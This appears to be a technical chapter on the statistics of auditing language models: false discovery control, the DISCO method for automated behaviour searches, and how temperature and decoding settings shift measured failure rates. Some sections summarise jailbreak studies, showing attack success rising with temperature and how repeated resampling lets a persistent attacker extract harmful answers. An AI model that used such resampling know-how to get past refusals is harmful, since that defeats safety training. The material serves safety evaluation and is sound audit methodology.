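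The reliability of a detected weakness depends much less on the auditor's skill. A poor search is less likely to find a weak group, but the limit on false alarms is the same for every search that follows the rules. But the test does not identify which of the chosen groups is weak, because the auditor may have bet on dozens of them before the wealth reached 20. An auditor who wants to report each weakness separately is testing many hypotheses and has to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported findings that are false.

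## Testing many behaviours at once: false discoveries in automated audits

An auditor who tests a model for 100 behaviours that it lacks, each at the 5% level, should expect about five false alarms. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. The risk grows with the number of tests because all 100 null hypotheses can be true at once. The two null hypotheses in an adaptive audit need no correction because they are never both true.

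Suppose instead that the model has five of the 100 behaviours and that each test has 80% power. The auditor should expect four true findings and 4.75 false ones, so more than half of the findings would be false. If the model had 50 of the behaviours, the same tests would give about 40 true findings and 2.5 false ones. How much to trust a finding therefore depends on how many of the tested behaviours the model has, which the auditor doesn't know.

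### Family-wise error and false discovery rate

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false alarm in the whole audit. The false discovery rate is the expected share of findings that are false, where the share is set to zero if an audit reports no findings. Limiting the family-wise error rate makes sense for a short list of accusations that must all be correct. Limiting the false discovery rate is usually enough for a long list of leads that engineers will check anyway.

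The standard corrections use p-values, which are the probability of data at least as extreme as the auditor's if the null hypothesis is true. Bonferroni's correction divides the permitted error by the number of tests, so with 100 tests and a 5% limit, a p-value must be at most 0.05% to reject the null hypothesis. In the earlier test of whether more than 20% of a model's summaries exceed 100 words, the auditor would then need 35 long summaries out of 100 instead of 28. If the model's true rate were 30%, the auditor's chance of detecting the behaviour would fall from 70% to 16%.

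Holm's method sorts the p-values and relaxes the limit after each rejection. With m tests, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.05/m, the next at most 0.05/(m − 1), and so on until a p-value exceeds its limit. The Benjamini–Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate instead. It finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05k/m, then reports the k behaviours with the smallest p-values. The table shows the limits when ten behaviours are tested, omitting the four with p-values above 0.05.

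| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.0054 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.040 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.030 |

Bonferroni reports one behaviour, Holm two and Benjamini–Hochberg five. The third behaviour's p-value is above its own Benjamini–Hochberg limit, but the method still reports that behaviour because the fifth behaviour's p-value is within its limit.

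The gap is often smaller than in this example. In simulated AI evaluations with yes/no scores, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found average power of 21% for Bonferroni, 22% for Holm and 26% for Benjamini–Hochberg.

Applying Benjamini–Hochberg at 5% limits the false discovery rate, which is the share of findings that are false, averaged over all the audits that could have happened, including those with no findings. *Incoherent Values?* (2026), which runs many tests on each of several language models and applies the method within each model, overstates this guarantee by saying that if the method declares k findings, at most about 5% of those k are expected to be false. If a model had none of the behaviours, the method would still report something in up to 5% of audits, and every one of those findings would be false.

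Benjamini–Hochberg also depends on how the tests are related. The original 1995 proof covered independent p-values, and a later one extended it to a form of positive correlation (Goeman, 2026, *A Uniform Improvement of the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure via e-Closure*). If the m tests could be related in any way, the auditor has to divide the permitted rate by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m. For 100 tests this sum is about 5.2, so a 10% target becomes 1.9%. Goeman's method never yields fewer findings than Benjamini–Hochberg under the same conditions, but it improves on it most when many of the tested behaviours are real, which an auditor of rare harms would not expect.

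### Certifying many behaviours

Certification also needs a correction if the auditor publishes a separate bound for each behaviour. For all 100 bounds to be correct with 95% confidence, each can have only a 0.05% chance of error. After n clean answers, the bound is then about −ln(0.0005)/n, or 7.6/n, instead of 3/n. With 300 clean answers, the bound rises from 0.99% to 2.50%. Ruling out a 1% failure rate takes 757 clean answers per behaviour, up from 299. This is a modest increase for 100 simultaneous claims, and it grows slowly with the number of behaviours. For 1,000 behaviours, the bound is about 9.9/n.

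The single claim "every behaviour is below its threshold" needs no correction for multiple testing if the auditor makes it only when all 100 tests pass at the 5% level. If the claim is false, at least one behaviour has a failure rate at or above its threshold, and that behaviour passes its test at most 5% of the time. The other 99 tests must also pass, so they cannot make a wrong claim more likely. This holds however the tests are correlated.

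A safe model can fail an audit that requires it to pass every test. Suppose a model's failure rate is 1 in 10,000 for each of 100 behaviours, a hundredth of the 1% threshold. If the auditor collects 299 separate answers per behaviour and allows no failures, the model passes any one test 97% of the time but passes all 100 only 5% of the time. If the auditor instead collects 473 answers per behaviour and allows one failure in each test, the model passes all 100 about 90% of the time.

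The exemption also no longer applies if any test fails. If 97 of 100 tests pass and an auditor reports that those 97 behaviours are below their thresholds, the auditor is making 97 separate claims, chosen after seeing the results. If all 100 failure rates were exactly at their thresholds, about five tests would pass by chance, and a report certifying those five behaviours would be wrong about all of them.

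### Benjamini–Hochberg with e-values

A sequential audit can use e-BH, a method from *False discovery rate control with e-values* (Wang and Ramdas, 2020) that replaces p-values with e-values. An e-value is a measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true, such as the wealth of an e-process when the auditor stops. e-BH sorts the e-values of K hypotheses from largest to smallest and finds the largest k for which the k-th e-value is at least K/(kα), where α is the target false discovery rate. It then reports the k behaviours with the largest e-values.

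With 100 hypotheses and a 10% target for the false discovery rate, a single finding needs an e-value of 1,000. Two findings need 500 each, and ten need 100 each. Strong evidence for several behaviours therefore lowers the threshold for all of them.

If the method reports R behaviours, each has an e-value of at least K/(αR). Each false finding adds 1/R to the false share of the report, and 1/R is at most α/K times that finding's e-value. The false share is therefore at most α/K times the sum of the e-values for all the behaviours that the model lacks. There are at most K of these e-values, each with an expected value of at most 1, so the expected false share is at most α.

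Correlation does not matter because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, whether or not the terms are related. This is useful in an audit, where behaviours such as flattery and agreeing with false claims may well appear in the same answers.

The drawback of e-BH is lower power. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) notes that its actual false discovery rate is often far below the target, so it misses findings that the target would have allowed. The loss is especially large for an auditor who converts p-values to e-values. Under one standard conversion, e = 0.5/√p, the required e-value of 1,000 corresponds to a p-value of 0.00000025, whereas Benjamini–Hochberg would accept 0.001. Wang and Ramdas recover some power by multiplying e-values by a "boosting" factor when their distribution under the null hypothesis is known. *Bringing closure to FDR control*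 (2025) gives a version of e-BH that reports at least as many findings with the same guarantee.

### Automated searches without a correction

Madras and colleagues tested whether language models that search for behaviours in other models produce reliable findings. Their five tasks involved ordinary quirks rather than dangerous behaviour. In the first four, the searching model looked for dishes whose recipes come out shorter in English than in French, topics on which a model never hedges, prompts that lead an image generator to draw orange cats, and prompts that lead one to draw right-handed people. The fifth concerned patterns that an image model can or cannot complete symmetrically.

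Nobody has a list of these models' true behaviours, so Madras and colleagues checked each finding with 100 fresh prompts. Their main estimate of the share of false findings is twice the share with p-values above 0.5, because p-values for absent behaviours are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and about half of them should exceed 0.5.

Five search methods without statistical tests had false discovery rates of 0.4 to 0.95. The methods ranged from asking the model about its own habits to using an "investigator agent" that kept a log and planned each batch of prompts from earlier answers. In one false discovery, an image model's description of itself led to the claim that it fails on dense patterns and dark backgrounds, but it completed 99 of 100 such images correctly.

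Results varied even more on single tasks. On the recipe task, a method that adapts its prompts to earlier answers had a false discovery rate of 83% when Gemini 3.5 Flash ran the search and 8% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A good result for one search method with one model is therefore weak evidence that the method is reliable.

Madras and colleagues then added a simple correction. Each method used half its budget to search for behaviours and the other half to test its proposals on new prompts, and e-BH was used to select which to report. This lowered the false discovery rate to around the 10% target on average, but it also removed 36% of the true findings. On the text tasks, the investigator agent had reported 7.5 behaviours per run, of which 4.0 passed the check. With the correction it reported 3.2, of which 3.0 passed. For most purposes the shorter list is better, because nearly half the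 behaviours on the longer list are false and readers can't tell which.

The correction did not always bring the rate down to its target. For right-handedness, the rate was still 29% for self-description and 21% for the adaptive method. Madras and colleagues suggest that some of the proposals were not properly testable, a problem that adjusting the thresholds cannot fix.

### How DISCO works

Part of the lost power comes from having to fix K before the audit. With a budget of 900 answers and 30 answers per test, an auditor could test up to 30 behaviours, so they must set K to 30. If they test only ten, every threshold is three times as high as necessary.

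Basing the e-value threshold on the number of behaviours actually tested is unsafe if the results influence that number. At a 10% false discovery rate target, a lone finding needs an e-value of 10 after one test, 20 after two and so on. An auditor could bet everything on reaching the current threshold in each test and stop at the first success. If the auditor tested up to 30 behaviours and the model had none of them, this strategy would produce a false finding about a third of the time.

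DISCO, the method that Madras and colleagues propose, uses the actual number but restricts what the search can learn from the results. It works in rounds:

1. A language model picks a candidate behaviour, either a new one or one already under test. It sees the wording of earlier candidates and how many rounds each has had, but only a rough category for the evidence.
2. When a candidate first comes up, the auditing model commits to a test, a baseline rate and a direction before anyone writes a prompt.
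3. A separate model call writes 20 to 50 prompts without seeing any earlier answers.
4. The audited model answers them, a grader labels the answers, and the planned test gives a p-value, p.
5. DISCO multiplies the candidate's wealth by κp^(κ − 1), where κ is a number between 0 and 1 fixed in advance. If κ is 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the wealth by 5 and a p-value of 0.25 leaves it unchanged.
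6. DISCO freezes the candidate, so that nobody can test it again, once its wealth reaches 50 or it has had three rounds. It also abandons candidates whose wealth falls below 0.99.
7. When the budget runs out, e-BH chooses the findings, with K equal to the number of candidates tested.

The rough categories in the first step are the "binning", and the basic version has three: below 0.99, from 0.99 to 50, and 50 or above. Because the search uses only the category, the exact wealth of an absent behaviour cannot affect how many other candidates the search opens. Given the category, the exact wealth and K are independent, so the proof step that failed when K could vary holds again.

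Freezing deals with the top category, where an absent behaviour's wealth may be very large. It gives each candidate only a few chances to get there, and simulation shows how likely that is. With one typical choice of settings, an absent behaviour reaches 50 within three rounds 0.26% of the time, and otherwise ends with an average wealth of 0.75. For 30 candidates and a 5% target, the false discovery rate is then at most

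0.05 × 0.75 + 30 × 0.0026 ≈ 0.12.

A tighter calculation that accounts for the limited budget gives 6.8%. To lower the guarantee to 5%, DISCO would run e-BH at 2.6%.

The experiments used a different guarantee, calculated after each run. It limits the false discovery rate to 10%, provided no absent behaviour reached a wealth of 50. The probability of this condition failing was at most about 4% on average for the text tasks and 2% for the image tasks. Without the condition, this probability is added to the 10% limit, which raises it to about 14% for text and 12% for images.

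### What DISCO found

All methods had the same budget for each task, between 400 and 900 answers. The closest competitor was a similar sequential search that fixed K at its maximum in advance.

| Average per run | DISCO | Fixed-K search | Separate tests, no correction for their number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed findings, text tasks | 7.11 | 4.39 | 7.86 |
| Confirmed findings, image tasks | 6.92 | 4.11 | 5.92 |

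DISCO made about two-thirds more findings than the fixed-K search, though on the symmetry task each made about one. Its estimated false discovery rate was at most 2% on every task. On the text tasks, the three-category version, which restricts the search's view of the evidence, confirmed 8.9 findings per run, compared with 5.3 for a version that saw the exact wealth and the model's answers. The version with more information has a weaker guarantee, so its final threshold can be much stricter.

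The method in the last column reported a behaviour as soon as that behaviour's wealth reached 10, however many others were under test. It found more behaviours than DISCO on the text tasks, and its estimated false discovery rate was also very low, which complicates the case for correction. This is probably because the language models mostly proposed behaviours that were real. When Madras and colleagues ran a separate simulation in which few of the tested behaviours were real, the same method exceeded its target false discovery rate and DISCO did not. An audit for rare harms probably resembles the simulation more than the text tasks.

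DISCO as tested would also struggle to find rare harms. The baselines in the written instructions ranged from 10% to 90%, and three rounds of 30 prompts give only 90 answers per candidate. A behaviour that occurs in 1% of answers would be absent from the first 30 about 74% of the time, and DISCO would often then abandon it. It would be absent from all 90 about 40% of the time.

The check with fresh prompts would probably miss a systematic grading error, because the same models that searched for the behaviours also wrote the new prompts and arranged the grading. Madras and colleagues acknowledge that a finding may not hold for prompts written differently.

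### Asking whether anything is wrong

An auditor who monitors a deployed system may first need to know only whether something has gone wrong somewhere. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (Bharti, Pal and Sulam, 2026) studies this problem for k parallel streams, such as results for different groups of patients. The null hypothesis is that nothing is wrong in any stream. This is the reverse of the all-pass claim, and it does need a correction, because each added stream is another chance of a false alarm.

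Each stream has its own betting wealth, starting at 1. The usual Bonferroni rule raises an alarm when any one wealth reaches k/α. With 250 streams at the 1% level, that is 25,000. Bharti and colleagues compare it with three ways of combining the streams, each with a threshold of 1/α, or 100:

| Evidence used | Growth of the expected waiting time, one bad stream | Growth of the expected waiting time, all streams bad |
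|---|---|---|
| Largest wealth (Bonferroni) | ln(1/α) + ln k | ln(1/α) + ln k |
| Average of all wealths | ln(1/α) + ln k | ln(1/α) |
| Product of all wealths | ln(1/α) + k ln k | (1/k) ln(1/α) |
| Half average, half product | ln(1/α) + ln k | (1/k) ln(1/α) |

These expressions are upper bounds for many streams and a small α, and they omit constant factors. The product quickly accumulates weak evidence from many streams, but when only one stream is bad, the losses in the others outweigh the evidence from that stream.

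In simulations with 250 streams, the product had not raised an alarm after 1,000 steps when about 1% of the streams were bad. When 75% were bad, it was the fastest method, needing fewer than 50 steps. The half-and-half test nearly matched the best method in both cases. Bharti and colleagues saw the same pattern with a medical-image model whose predictions were biased on eight of ten groups of images. The product and the half-and-half test were fastest on the original model. After the researchers corrected its predictions for every group except colon endoscopy, the average and Bonferroni were fastest.

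The product is also a problem for language model audits because it is a fair bet only if the streams are independent. Suppose a bet doubles a stake of 1 or loses it with equal probability, so its expected value is 1. If two behaviours always occur in the same answers, the product of their wealths is the square of one bet's wealth, which has an expected value of 2. The average of the wealths stays fair under any correlation and is close to the best choice when few behaviours have gone wrong.

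After an alarm, the auditor knows that something is wrong but not which behaviour is responsible. If 50 behaviours each have a wealth of 15 and another 50 each have 6, the average is 10.5, which is enough for an alarm at the 10% level. With the same 10% target, e-BH reports nothing, because 50 findings would each need a wealth of 20 and 100 would each need 10. The auditor has to keep testing to find the source of the alarm.

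### Shared transcripts

Grading each answer for every behaviour saves a great deal of money. Certifying one of 100 behaviours takes 757 clean answers, and the same 757 can be used for all 100, instead of 75,700 separate answers. Sharing answers makes the results correlated, but Bonferroni, the all-pass claim and e-BH all remain valid under correlation.

Wang, Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure*, point out that in a sequential audit, an e-process may lose its guarantee if the auditor decides when to stop it by looking at another behaviour's data. Suppose an auditor grades 1,000 saved transcripts for insults, then grades them again for threats, in the same order. If insults and threats tend to occur together, the auditor already knows roughly where the threats will be and can stop just after a cluster of them, when the wealth overstates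 the evidence.

Wang and colleagues prove that the guarantee holds if, given the current prompt, the model's results for all behaviours are independent of everything that came before. The results for different behaviours can still be correlated with one another. A fixed model that answers each prompt in a new conversation meets the independence condition, as long as the auditor grades each answer for every behaviour before moving on to the next. The condition may fail if the model remembers earlier conversations.

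A more serious mistake is to think of a behaviour and test for it using the same transcripts. Among 100 independent tests for behaviours that a model lacks, the smallest p-value is below 0.7% half the time. An auditor who notices the most striking pattern in a set of transcripts, then tests only that pattern on the same transcripts, will often get a p-value this low by chance. The simple correction and DISCO both avoid this by testing on new answers. Madras and colleagues leave open whether a method could let auditors safely reuse data or revise a hypothesis during the search.

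### Unreported tests and pre-registration

Every correction depends on counting all the tests an auditor ran. Suppose an auditor tests 100 behaviours that a model lacks, reports the ten with the lowest p-values, and applies Bonferroni as if those were the only tests. The threshold for each p-value is then 0.5% instead of 0.05%, and the chance of at least one false alarm is 39% instead of 5%.

The auditor may still drop uninteresting behaviours after seeing the results. Wang and Ramdas show that e-BH keeps its guarantee if the auditor multiplies the target rate by the share of hypotheses that remain. If ten of 100 hypotheses remain, a 10% target becomes 1%, and a lone finding still needs an e-value of 1,000, so dropping behaviours does not lower the threshold.

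Automated searches make it harder to count the hypotheses tested, because a language model can propose, reword and abandon dozens in minutes. A reworded hypothesis counts as a new one if the auditor chose the wording after seeing the answers.

Pre-registration means fixing the hypothesis and the analysis before collecting the data. This rules out choices made after seeing the data, which a count of hypotheses would miss. An auditor who waits to see whether a rate looks high or low, and then runs a one-sided test in that direction at the 5% level, has a 10% risk of a false alarm from what looks like a single test. DISCO's auditing model could choose among five kinds of statistical test, so it would have had many such choices if the software had not locked the plan before the first prompt. Someone outside the audit needs the full log of plans and candidates to check this, because the list of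 findings doesn't show how many tests were run.

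## Temperature and decoding settings: studies that ask the same question many times

An auditor who preregisters a plan should specify the decoding settings in it, because the same model can fail once in 1,000 answers at one temperature and never at another. Safety evaluations often use temperature zero. *When Choices Become Risks* (2026) tests 14 models on harmful requests, some posed as multiple-choice questions. It uses temperature zero where possible and the provider's default otherwise, so some of its comparisons are between models at different settings.

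### How temperature changes the chance of a failure

Before each token of an answer, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit. The software divides these logits by the temperature, T, and converts them into probabilities:

p_i(T) = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T),

where z_i is the logit of token i. This is the same as raising each token's probability at T = 1 to the power 1/T, then rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. A temperature below 1 makes likely tokens likelier still, and a temperature above 1 gives unlikely tokens more of a chance. The formula has no value at T = 0, so the software simply takes the likeliest token, which is called greedy decoding.

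Two other settings remove unlikely tokens before sampling. Top-k keeps only the k most likely tokens. Top-p, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen total, such as 0.9.

Suppose the first token determines whether an answer is a failure. The table shows three prompts. On the first two, the first token can be either one failing token or one clean token. On the third, it can be one failing token, with a probability of 40%, or any of three clean tokens, with a probability of 20% each.

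| Setting | Rare failure | Likely failure | Failure against three clean tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1.2 | 0.32% | 58% | 37% |
| T = 1 | 0.1% | 60% | 40% |
| T = 0.7 | 0.005% | 64% | 47% |
| T = 0.3 | 1 in 10 billion | 79% | 77% |
| Greedy | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| T = 1, top-p 0.9 | 0 | 60% | 40% |

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.7 makes the rare failure about 19 times rarer, and top-p sampling at 0.9 removes it because the clean token alone has a probability above 0.9. The other two failures become more common as the temperature falls. On the third prompt, most answers at T = 1 are clean, but greedy decoding fails every time because the failing token is more likely than any single clean token.

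Lowering the temperature can therefore raise or lower the average failure rate over many prompts. If a model has the rare failure on 99% of prompts and the likely failure on 1%, its average failure rate is 0.70% at T = 1, 0.65% at T = 0.7 and 1% with greedy decoding. If the likely failure had a probability of 40% instead of 60%, the three rates would be 0.50%, 0.36% and zero.

An auditor can't use the one-token formula to convert the failure rate of longer answers from one temperature to another, because the effect depends on how the risk is spread across the answer. Suppose a 0.1% failure rate comes from 100 points in the answer, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of going wrong. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.7 then makes failures about 140 times rarer, rather than the 19 times given by the one-token formula.

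An upper bound on the failure rate holds only for the decoding setting the auditor tested. Model A from earlier, which fails 0.1% of the time on every prompt, might never fail with greedy decoding. A million greedy answers to fresh prompts without a failure would put its greedy failure rate below 3 in a million, while users at T = 1 would see about one failure per thousand answers.

### More changed labels but fewer harmful answers

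Several studies find that more random sampling makes safety-trained models easier to misuse. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) cites work by Huang and colleagues in which changing the decoding settings alone substantially raised the rate of harmful answers. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reports that attacks on two safety-trained reasoning models generally succeeded more often as temperature, top-p or top-k rose. Temperature had the largest effect. On WildJailbreak, a set of prompts designed to get around refusals, attack success rose sharply once temperature exceeded 0.8. This is what we would expect from the first column of the table for models that usually refuse.

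*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026), first posted in December 2025 and revised in October 2026, found a less simple pattern for direct requests. Larsen sent 876 harmful prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures, with top-p and top-k turned off. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each of the 70,080 answers as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance. The table shows the share of prompts whose five answers at one temperature did not all get the same label.

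| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
| 1 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

Labels changed more often at higher temperatures, but the rate of full compliance was lowest at T = 1, at 3.0%. Larsen's totals imply an average of about 6% across all four temperatures. Larsen suggests that answers at high temperatures may be too incoherent to help with the request. Another possible explanation, illustrated by the likely failures in the first table, is that a model that usually complies with a prompt will comply less often as the temperature rises. The dataset included such prompts. Models complied with requests for copyrighted text 46% of the time, and this category was by far the least stable.

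The share of prompts whose labels change across repeated answers is a poor guide to the failure rate, partly because it rises with the number of repeats. A prompt that fails 5% of the time has a 23% chance of producing both labels in five answers and a 64% chance in twenty. Many of the changes were also only between refusal and partial compliance. An average of 24.9% of prompts changed label over all 20 answers, but only 11.4% did when Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal.

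Larsen concludes that one answer per prompt is unreliable and recommends between one and ten, depending on the temperature. For Llama, a single answer matched the majority label of all 20 answers for 92.5% of prompts. Agreement with the majority matters for classifying individual prompts. But an auditor estimating a failure rate already gets an unbiased estimate from one answer per prompt, and learns more from a new prompt than from a repeat. A majority label can also hide harmful answers, because a prompt that produces four of them in 20 counts as a refusal.

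### A failure rate that fell as the temperature rose

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) borrows from reliability engineering, where testers expose components to heat or vibration to make them fail sooner. Temperature is the equivalent stress for a language model. In a calibration run with Gemma 3N E4B, the failure rate rose from 5.5% at temperature 0 to 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.

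The main experiment did not show this pattern. Broadwater sent 90 other prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories, to four models at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 0.8. The failure rate changed little for GPT-4o, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B, the model from the calibration run. For GPT-OSS 20B, it fell from about 8% at a temperature of 0 to about 3% at 0.8.

That fall may have nothing to do with harm. Broadwater counted any answer that was not both safe and coherent as a failure. At T = 0, gibberish made up 6.1 percentage points of GPT-OSS's 7.8% failure rate, and harmful answers only 1.3 points. Fewer incoherent answers at higher temperatures could account for the whole difference. Still, changing only the temperature moved the measured rate by about five points, which is a reason for caution about Richter and colleagues' use of a change in sampling settings to define a harmless shift.

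Broadwater also compares three answers per prompt with 100, both at T = 0, and concludes that testing only three misses failures. Gemma and GPT-OSS scored 0.978 and 0.989 out of 1 in the three-answer test, but failed 19.5% and 7.8% of the time in the 100-answer test. Under the same scoring rules, the labels from the 100-answer test give scores of about 0.88 and 0.92. The extra repeats can't explain these lower scores, because the expected average is the same for three answers as for 100. Something else must have differed between the two tests, perhaps the grading.

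### One greedy answer against 10,000 sampled ones

Repeating a request changes the chance of seeing at least one failure. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) collected one greedy answer and 10,000 answers at T = 1 for each of 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, without any jailbreaks. The table shows the share of requests that produced a harmful answer.

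| Model | One greedy answer | At least one of 10,000 answers at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The columns differ in both the decoding setting and the number of answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, the 74% figure is compatible with an average failure rate at T = 1 anywhere from 0.0074% to 74%. The rate would be 0.0074%, far below the greedy rate of 1.6%, if each request in that 74% produced exactly one harmful answer in 10,000, and 74% if every answer to those requests were harmful.

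Comparing one greedy answer with one answer at T = 1 would isolate the effect of decoding, and comparing one answer with 10,000, all at T = 1, would isolate the effect of repetition. Repetition probably explains much of the gap in the table. A request with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 63% chance of producing at least one harmful answer in 10,000 attempts. A grader that wrongly flags one clean answer in 10,000 would have the same chance of flagging at least one, even if every answer were clean.

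The right-hand column matters for a persistent attacker who can resend a request thousands of times, while the average rate at T = 1 matters more for ordinary users who ask once. The two measures can rank models differently. Angell and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B switched order after 1,000 answers per request.

Larsen estimated how many attempts an attacker would need. In 454 of the 3,504 combinations of model and prompt, at least one of the 20 answers complied, and among those 454 the median expected number of attempts before compliance was two. The median is low partly because Larsen included only combinations that complied at least once in 20 answers. A combination with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would have only a 2% chance of being included.

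### Why repeats at temperature zero add so little

If greedy decoding were perfectly reproducible, every repeat would copy the first answer. An auditor who sent 90 prompts 100 times each and saw no failures would then have 90 trials, which give an upper bound of 3.3% on the failure rate. Treating the 9,000 answers as independent would give 0.033%, a hundred times too low. Broadwater avoids this mistake by resampling whole prompts instead of single answers when estimating the uncertainty in the temperature comparison.

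Greedy decoding also does not make an audit of fresh prompts more precise. It removes the prediction noise, but the data noise is larger by the same amount for a given failure rate.

In practice, greedy answers vary. Larsen found that Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical greedy answers to 73.4% of prompts, while Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 17.6%. The random seeds cannot have caused the variation, because a seed affects only the sampling step, which greedy decoding skips.

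The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add them can change the result. With three significant digits, for example, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. As *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains, a difference in the last bit can change which token ranks first when the two highest scores are almost equal.

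Providers process many users' requests together in batches, and the software may add numbers in a different order when the size or shape of the batch changes. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), citing work by Thinking Machines Lab, notes that a calculation that is perfectly repeatable for a given batch can still give a user different answers, because the user's request lands in a different batch each time. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few parts of the network, and *DiFR* (2025) notes that the choice of parts can also depend on other requests in the batch.

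Rounding differences between repeats are a poor substitute for sampling. If a failing token has a probability of 1 in 1,000 at T = 1, its logit is 6.9 below that of the clean token, which is far too large a gap for a last-bit difference to close. Rounding can still cause a failure indirectly, by changing a harmless word early in the answer and so altering what follows. These failures depend on the server's hardware and traffic as well as the model, so repeats sent when traffic is light may not represent the model's behaviour when it is heavy.

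Operators who control the server can remove most of the variation:

- *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that 32-bit arithmetic largely solves the problem, while the 16-bit formats remain sensitive to the batch size and the number of graphics processors.
- Thinking Machines Lab wrote software that adds numbers in the same order for every batch size. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that it produced identical answers in 1,000 runs of Qwen3-8B, at an overhead of about 61.5%, which another team later reduced to about 34%.
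- *BlockLock* (2026) avoids special software by fixing the batch size and shape, and protects only the requests that need to be reproducible.

These methods make an audit easier to check, but the identical repeats they produce add no information about the failure rate. At temperatures above zero, rounding matters less because sampling already varies the answers. It may still do some harm, since *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) points out that it shifts the token probabilities themselves.

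### What current APIs let an auditor fix

Auditors can no longer choose the temperature for several of the strongest commercial models. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove the temperature, top-p and log-probability settings from a request unless they set reasoning effort to "none". That option is available for GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not for GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. A temperature test with reasoning off does not cover the same model with reasoning on.

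Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit temperature, top-p and top-k. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1*, a page about the previous version on Amazon's cloud service, says that temperature must be 1 or unset, top-p must be 0.99 or unset, and top-k is unavailable. Even a top-p of 0.99 would eliminate the rare failure in the first table.

The auditor can still choose the reasoning effort on these models, so any stated bound should specify it. This setting is easy to overlook when comparing versions. The default is medium for Claude Opus 5.5 and high for Claude Fable 5.2, so an auditor who leaves it unset changes both the model and the effort.

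An advantage of an API that fixes the decoding settings is that an audit through it tests the same settings customers will get. By contrast, anyone who runs an open-weight model can choose any temperature, including ones the developer never tested.

### Carrying a result to another setting

An auditor who has the token probabilities can sometimes reuse answers from one decoding setting to estimate the failure rate at another. Each answer gets a weight equal to its probability at the new setting divided by its probability at the old one. The estimate is the total weight of the failures divided by the number of answers. Angell and colleagues use the same calculation to estimate a model's failure rate from the answers of a deliberately unsafe version of that model.

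The main condition is that any answer possible at the new setting must also have been possible at the old one. Answers sampled at T = 1 without truncation meet this condition for any other setting. Greedy answers do not meet it for any setting that involves sampling, and answers sampled with top-p cannot be used to detect the failures that truncation removed.

In the one-token example, 10,000 answers at T = 1 would contain about ten rare failures. Weighting each failure by 0.052 gives an estimated failure rate of 5 in 100,000 at T = 0.7. Observing ten failures directly at T = 0.7 would take about 193,000 answers.

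Reweighting quickly becomes unreliable as answers get longer, because each answer's weight is a product over all its tokens. Suppose each token is a choice between two options with probabilities of 80% and 20% at T = 1. By a standard approximation, 10,000 answers reweighted to T = 0.7 are equivalent to about 220 answers sampled directly at that temperature if each is 100 tokens long, and to less than one if each is 300 tokens long.

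If a run finds no instances of the behaviour, the reweighted estimate is zero at every setting, so the auditor needs an upper bound instead. Top-p sampling has a simple one, because a top-p of 0.9 keeps at least 90% of the probability at each step and so cannot multiply any token's probability by more than 1/0.9. If the upper bound without truncation is 1%, the bound with a top-p of 0.9 is 1.11% for one-token answers and 2.87% for ten-token answers. By 44 tokens, it exceeds 100%.

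When the answer is a single token with two options, such as "yes" or "no", the failure rate under greedy decoding is at most twice the rate at T = 1, because greedy decoding fails only on prompts where the failing option has a probability of at least 50% at T = 1. There is no useful limit like this for long answers, because even the greedy answer may be extremely improbable as a whole. For most audits of free text, the auditor therefore has to collect new answers at the new setting.

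### Testing for a mixture of settings

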